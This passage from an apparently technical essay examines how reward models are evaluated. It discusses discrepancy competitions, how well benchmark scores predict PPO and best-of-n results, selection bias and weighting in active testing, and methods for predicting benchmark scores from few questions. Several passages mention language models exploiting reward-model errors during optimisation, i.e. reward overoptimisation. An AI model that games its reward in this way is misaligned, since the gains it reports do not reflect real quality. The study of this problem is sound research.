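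*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examined which errors matter by building accuracy tests from responses of different quality. Tests that paired a top response with a middling one best predicted results after PPO, while those that paired a middling response with a poor one best predicted results after best-of-$n$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly warns that comparing average rewards misses differences among high-reward responses, which have a larger impact on training. A discrepancy search could consider only pairs in which at least one reward model scores a response very highly, but the published rule has no such condition.

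The source of the responses may matter too. Luo and colleagues drew theirs from 20 existing language models, none of which was being trained against the ten reward models, so the pool might not include responses that developed to exploit a reward model. Razin and colleagues found that reward models worked poorly for training when they were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on those of the language model in training. Wen and colleagues, however, found that taking test responses from the language model in training did not consistently improve predictions. Responses from existing models can therefore be useful, but they may miss failures that appear only after long optimisation.

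The weakest premise is that another reward model won't share the error. On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 53.4% of the hard comparisons, and the Mistral-based reward model that came third in the competition was wrong in 64.7%. These figures add up to 118.1%, so both models must be wrong in at least 18.1% of the comparisons. In those cases they prefer the same wrong response, so searching for comparisons where they disagree can't reveal the error, however large the pool.

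Shared errors don't affect which of two reward models is more accurate, but they can affect which is safer to use. For example, both may prefer an elaborate wrong answer to a plain right one, the first by a tiny margin and the second by a huge one. Optimisation is likely to exploit the second model's error much faster, but a competition that counts wins treats the two models the same because both chose the wrong answer. Items with known answers can expose such errors, which is a strong reason to keep fixed benchmarks alongside any competition.

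### Whether benchmark rank predicts results

The last step of the argument, that a reward model that wins disputes will train a better language model, is untested. Luo and colleagues trained no language models with their ten reward models. Several studies have tested whether reward models that score higher on fixed benchmarks train better language models.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-$n$ and 0.61 with results from PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. Reversed labels are an artificial kind of error, so results may be harder to predict for real reward models with consistent biases.

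Liu and colleagues found that RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of language models after PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. But they had only four reward models, and even the higher correlation could plausibly be due to chance ($p=0.07$).

Frick and colleagues report that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes the experiment. Nine reward models each chose preferred responses to 8,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices and collected 12,190 human votes on the trained models. This is an unusually direct test of human preference, but nine reward models are few for estimating a correlation.

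In the largest study, Malik and colleagues found that the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models used in PPO | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
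| Related base model and matching prompts, decent or good | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Related base model and matching prompts, poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model or different training prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models but did not rank the others usefully. Among the 14 that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and training result was about −0.72. The highest scorer, at 72.9, barely improved the language model, while one that scored 55.6 produced the best result. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model in training. A single ranking of reward models from different families, whether from a fixed benchmark or a competition, therefore can't reliably identify the best one for a particular training run.

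Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked how to build a better benchmark. They had 14 reward models select from up to 1,024 responses to maths problems, and tracked both the reward model's own score and the true reward as selection became stronger. Their degree of over-optimisation is

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

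where $f$ is the curve for the true reward, $g$ is the curve for the reward model's own score, and $x$ measures how far selection has moved the responses from the language model's usual ones. A value near zero means that the two curves stay close together.

Kim and colleagues then tried 16 ways of building a test from the same problems. The design of RewardBench's maths section, which pairs short human solutions with longer, incorrect ones written by machines, explained at most 3% of the variation in $\gamma$. Another design explained 84% to 94% of it. That design used three right and three wrong solutions from various language models, and every right solution had to outscore every wrong one. But the designs that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting results after PPO, so Kim and colleagues advise against treating $\gamma$ as the goal.

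Luo and colleagues' pool follows part of this advice, since its responses also come from many language models. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Kim and colleagues tested every reward model on the same items and checked the scores against actual use. For best-of-$n$ selection, RewardBench 2 currently has much better evidence behind it than the discrepancy ranking. But its correlation of 0.87 covers reward models from very weak to very strong, and may be lower among the best. Malik and colleagues also saw signs that developers had tuned reward models to the original RewardBench.

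An evaluator could test the discrepancy ranking directly without much computation by using best-of-$n$, which requires no training. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues, by comparison, took two days on 16 GPUs. The evaluator could have all ten reward models choose among the same responses to problems with known answers, and check whether the competition's winner picks correct responses more often than the model ranked last.

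## Estimating an overall ranking from selected items

An evaluator who judges only some items can still estimate a ranking over the whole pool, as long as every item that could affect the result has some chance of selection. A maximum discrepancy competition doesn't meet this condition. Suppose two reward models, A and B, score 10,000 items and disagree on 500. A judge checks the ten sharpest disagreements and finds A right on seven. Depending on which model is right on the other 490, B could be more accurate over the whole pool by as much as 4.86 percentage points, or A by as much as 4.94. Even if the judge checked the 100 sharpest disagreements and found A right on 70, B could still lead by as much as 3.6 points, or A by as much as 4.4.

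Weighting each result by one over its chance of selection can't correct this, because the items left out had no chance at all. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, calculate the resulting error. If $I$ is the set of items that a rule can never select from a pool of $N$, the weighted estimate is expected to leave out

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in I}L_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the contribution of item $n$ to the total. For an accuracy gap, $L_n$ is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The missing sum depends on verdicts that nobody has collected. An evaluator can fill the hole only with an assumption, such as the Rasch model's implication that A has the same chance of winning every dispute.

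### A random sample of disputed items

For two reward models, the repair is simple. The evaluator counts the disputed items by computer, gets verdicts on a random sample of them, and multiplies. In the pool above, the disagreement rate is 5%. If A wins 70 of 100 randomly chosen disputes, the disagreement identity gives an accuracy gap of

$$0.05\times(2\times0.70-1)=0.020,$$

or 2.0 percentage points in A's favour.

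The disagreement rate is an exact count, so only the win share is uncertain. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or about 0.046. The formula multiplies the win share by $2\times0.05$, so the standard error of the gap is 0.46 points. The estimated gap is therefore 2.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points.

A random sample of 100 items from the whole pool would contain only about five disputes. Each item would add 1 to A's lead with probability 0.035, subtract 1 with probability 0.015, and otherwise add nothing. The variance per item is $0.05-0.02^2=0.0496$, which gives the lead a standard error of 2.2 points and a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The expected lead is only 2 points, so the sample would be too small to tell which reward model is better. Matching the precision of 100 random disputes would take about 2,360 verdicts on items drawn at random from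 the whole pool.

This method estimates the difference between two accuracies, but not the accuracies themselves. The difference would be the same whether the two reward models were both right on 9,400 of the 9,500 items they agree on or on only 5,000.

The ranking error comes from judging only the sharpest disputes, not from ignoring agreements. Suppose A is right on 20 of the 50 sharpest disputes and on 330 of the other 450. A wins 350 of all 500, or 70%. An evaluator who judged only the 50 sharpest would see A win 40% and would rank it below B. A random sample of 100 disputes would include about ten of the sharpest, and A would win about 70 of the 100.

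Luo and colleagues compared their selection only with random items from the whole pool. They attribute the unstable rankings from random items to a lack of meaningful disagreement. That is a fair explanation, because if two models disagree on 5% of a pool, ten random items will include no disagreement 60% of the time. But choosing ten items at random from those the models disagree on would also solve that problem. Comparing the sharpest disagreements with random ones would show how much stability the extremes add.

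With ten reward models, the evaluator can set aside the items on which all ten prefer the same response. Suppose 3,000 items remain and the judge rules on a random sample of 450. Each verdict applies to all ten models, so two models that disagree on 500 of the 3,000 items will have about 75 of their disputes judged. If one of them wins 70% of these, the margin of error on their accuracy gap is about 1.1 percentage points. If the 450 verdicts were instead divided among the 45 pairs, with ten random disputes for each, the margin would be about 2.8 points.

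### Unequal chances and weights

An evaluator who wants extra verdicts on the sharpest disputes, perhaps to look for serious failures, can use weighting to avoid distorting the overall estimate. In the last example, the evaluator could judge all 50 of the sharpest disputes and a random 50 of the other 450, counting each of the milder ones nine times. A would win 20 of the sharpest and about 37 of the milder ones, a raw win share of 57%. Weighting brings it back to about 70%.

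The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 1.0 points, wider than the 0.8 that a random sample of 100 of the 500 disputes would give. The 0.8 accounts for the sample being a fifth of all disputes. A weighted estimate is generally most precise when each item's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of its contribution. Every dispute moves the accuracy gap by one item, up or down, so equal chances of selection give the most precise estimate.

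Unequal chances help more when some items matter far more than others. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, estimated the average loss of a single model, which often comes mostly from a few bad mistakes. A second model, the surrogate, predicted the loss on each unlabelled item, and the items with larger predicted losses had a higher chance of selection. An unweighted average of the results would make the model look worse than it is, so Kossen and colleagues used weights that Farquhar and colleagues had derived. Suppose the evaluator labels $M$ of $N$ items, and the $m$-th choice had probability $q_m$ among the items that remained. Let $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ be the probability it would have had if all the remaining items were equally likely. Its weight is then

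$$v_m=1+\frac{(N-M)(u_m-q_m)}{(N-m)\,q_m}.$$

The weight is 1 when $q_m=u_m$, larger for less likely choices, and smaller for more likely ones. If the evaluator labels the whole pool, every weight is 1. The simpler weight $1/(Nq_m)$ doesn't work on its own because the evaluator can't choose the same item twice.

On two simpler image datasets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, it needed about half as many. But a poor surrogate can make active testing worse than random sampling. This happened when Kossen and colleagues trained an image classifier on only 250 examples and used its own uncertainty to choose test items. When a model is confidently wrong, its uncertainty is low, so its worst mistakes are unlikely to be selected. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and needs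 less compute, worked much better as the surrogate because it made different mistakes.

Items that are very unlikely to be selected can also make the estimate erratic. Suppose an evaluator plans to judge 100 of 500 disputes, and the first one selected had a selection probability of 0.00001. Its weight would be about 160, more than the other 99 verdicts would normally have together. Most samples would contain no such item and miss its contribution, while an occasional sample would greatly exaggerate it. The weights are right on average, but an evaluator who runs the test once could still get an estimate that is far off.

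Kossen and colleagues therefore gave every item a minimum chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues describe a way to do this for any rule that always takes the top item. With probability $\varepsilon$, the evaluator chooses at random from all the remaining items, and otherwise follows the rule. No weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$.

A discrepancy competition could easily adopt this change, but most of the verdicts would add little evidence about the pool. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 100 verdicts on 500 disputes, about 80 verdicts go to the sharpest disputes and 20 to random ones. The 20 random verdicts carry about 90% of the total weight, so the margin of error on the accuracy gap is roughly twice as wide as it would be with 100 random disputes.

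Correcting selection bias matters more for evaluation than for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias can even help when training neural networks, because it partly offsets overfitting. A ranking has no such error to offset, so the fact that biased selection can work in training does not justify using it in evaluation.

### When both answers can be wrong

Two language models can give different answers that are both wrong. If the questions have definite final answers, a computer can still find the questions that the models answer differently, and the judge can rule on a random sample of those.

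Suppose the answers differ on 1,200 of 10,000 maths problems. In a random 100 of these, only A is right on 40, only B is right on 25, and neither is right on 35. The estimated accuracy gap is

$$0.12\times\frac{40-25}{100}=0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.9. A random 100 problems from the whole pool would have a margin of about 5.5. The sample of differing answers is still much better, though the 35 problems that neither model solves use up verdicts without showing which one is ahead.

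The evaluator could give a problem a lower chance of selection and a larger weight when neither answer matches the one most other models give, since both are then probably wrong. The chance must stay above zero because the majority may be wrong.

Stories and advice have no final answer to compare, and two responses that look similar can differ in one important detail. An evaluator interested in people's preferences therefore can't safely exclude any prompt. They can sample prompts with dissimilar responses more often and weight the votes to correct for this, but prompts with similar responses still need some chance of being selected.

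All of this assumes that both models have already answered every prompt. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that research on active testing typically treats labels as the main cost and ignores other costs. That is reasonable for reward models, which can score a large pool cheaply. For a language model that reasons at length, generating 10,000 answers may cost more than judging 100.

### Predicting the full score

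To avoid running a whole benchmark, evaluators can try to predict a model's score from a few of the questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used 100 selected questions to estimate accuracy on the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) selected the 100 questions on which models disagree most.

Their method starts with source models, which have already answered every question. If model $m$ gives option $c$ a probability of $f_c^m$, and a question has $C$ options, its disagreement score is

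$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\max_m f_c^m.$$

A question with four options scores 0.25 if all the models are certain of the same option, and 1 if every option has at least one model certain of it. A new model answers only the 100 highest-scoring questions. A random forest trained on the source models then predicts the new model's score on the full set of questions from the probabilities the new model gave to each option.

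As in a discrepancy competition, most questions have no chance of being selected. But Rubinstein and colleagues use a model's answers to the selected questions to estimate its full score, rather than treating the result on those questions as the final score. They assume that the relationship between those answers and the full score is the same for new models as for the source models, and they test this assumption on models released later.

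| Questions | Scoring method | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Share correct | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| 100 random | Prediction | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| 100 with most disagreement | Prediction | 1.07 | 0.987 |

Prediction accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction in error, but selecting items by disagreement accounts for most of the improvement in the ranking. This is good evidence that such items can help recover an overall ranking when the evaluator knows how results on them relate to the full score.

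Learning that relation requires many models. The rank correlation was 0.787 with ten source models and 0.844 with 30, both lower than the correlation from scoring 100 random questions. Luo and colleagues' competition had ten reward models, which is far too few for this approach.

The method cut the time needed to test a model on MMLU from 8.53 hours on one graphics processor to 0.07. But it first required running 385 source models, which took about 3,284 hours, so the method saves time overall only after 389 evaluations. A developer who tests hundreds of versions during training could run that many, and one who downloads existing results could skip most of the set-up. The method also needs probabilities for a fixed set of answer options, so it doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarisation.

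Other methods use item response theory to estimate a new model's ability from a few questions and predict its results on the rest. All of them, including the adaptive versions, rely on data from old models to predict how a new one will behave.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this assumption with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. In one test, they drew the source models and new models at random from the same set. In another, the source models were the weaker half and the new models were the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points when each new model answered 50 questions. P-IRT and GP-IRT are the two methods based on item response theory.

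| Method | Similar models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The best method for similar models became one of the worst for stronger ones. The item response methods did much better, but no longer beat a plain random sample. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) still did. It starts with the share of random questions a model answers correctly, then corrects it using predictions based on the source models, much as PP-Rank corrects votes. Because the questions are random, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it much.

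Asking more random questions may be the easier solution. With 100 questions, random sampling had an error of 3.1 points for stronger models, lower than any method had with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the sample also beats every method when the models are similar, but their averages don't support this. For similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100.

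Rubinstein and colleagues also tried predicting the scores of the top 30% of models from those of the weaker half. The rank correlation was 0.892, barely better than the 0.874 from 100 random questions. They consider such a large gap between old and new models unrealistic, whereas Zhang and colleagues regard testing stronger models as the main purpose of a benchmark. Even the correlation of 0.892 overstates how accurate the predicted scores were. A random forest predicts by averaging the scores of source models, so it can't predict a score above the best of them. The weakest new model in this test scored 8.18 points higher than the strongest source model, so every predicted score must have been at least that much too low.

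Researchers disagree about how much the choice of questions matters. Zhang and colleagues found that it added little once a regression predicted the full score. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, did better than random sets by choosing questions that are informative about the total score but overlap little with one another. This advantage disappeared when they had very few source models.

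Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Is Almost Enough?* why randomly chosen questions usually work well but occasionally fail badly. Models tend to get the same questions right, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. Testing more models doesn't average this error away.

A shared error does much less damage to a ranking. Suppose each model's results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from question to question, and any two models' results have a correlation of $\rho$. With $k$ random questions from a large benchmark, the standard error of one score is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and that of the gap between two models is

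$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With 100 questions, $\sigma=0.4$ and $\rho=0.9$, each model's score has a standard error of 4 points, but the gap between the two scores has a standard error of only 1.8 points. The gap's standard error is this small only when both models answer the same questions.

Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, draws many random sets of items and keeps the set on which a few cheap models' scores best match their scores on a larger random sample. Across 44 text benchmarks and six sample sizes, it reduced the average error from 3.47 points to 2.92. It also had lower errors than competing methods when the new models differed from earlier ones in strength, family or release date. BestRand gains precision by choosing a typical set of items rather than an extreme one.

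### What a discrepancy ranking should publish

Readers need to know what is in the pool and how large it is. Suppose an evaluator starts with 10,000 items and adds 10,000 easy ones that all the reward models get right. Every disagreement rate and accuracy gap halves, but the sharpest disputes stay the same, and so does a discrepancy ranking, as long as the new items don't change the models' score ranges.

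Researchers should specify the selection rule exactly enough for someone else to repeat it, preferably as working code. Luo and colleagues write that they take the ten largest discrepancies across the whole dataset, but their printed algorithm takes the ten largest for each prompt. Each prompt has only ten pairs of responses, so the printed algorithm would select every pair in the pool.

Luo and colleagues publish a chart of win shares for all 45 pairs of reward models. Adding each pair's disagreement rate would require no extra verdicts and would show the largest possible accuracy gap between the two models. To estimate the actual gap, readers also need win shares from randomly chosen disputes, reported separately from those for the sharpest disputes.

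The evaluator should also report every model's results on one common set of items, and include a random control sample. In the earlier example of ten reward models, half of the 450 verdicts could go to the sharpest disputes and half to a random sample of the 3,000 items on which the models are not unanimous. For two models that disagree on 5% of the pool, the random sample would estimate the accuracy gap with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The evaluator can also use this sample to give each model a range of plausible ranks. If human verdicts are scarce, *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for calculating such ranges from a few human verdicts and many by a language model.

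The control sample should include some items on which all the reward models agree, because a search for disagreement can't find the errors they share. If every model scores the worse response higher on 20 of 100 such items chosen at random, even the winner of the competition has a serious weakness.
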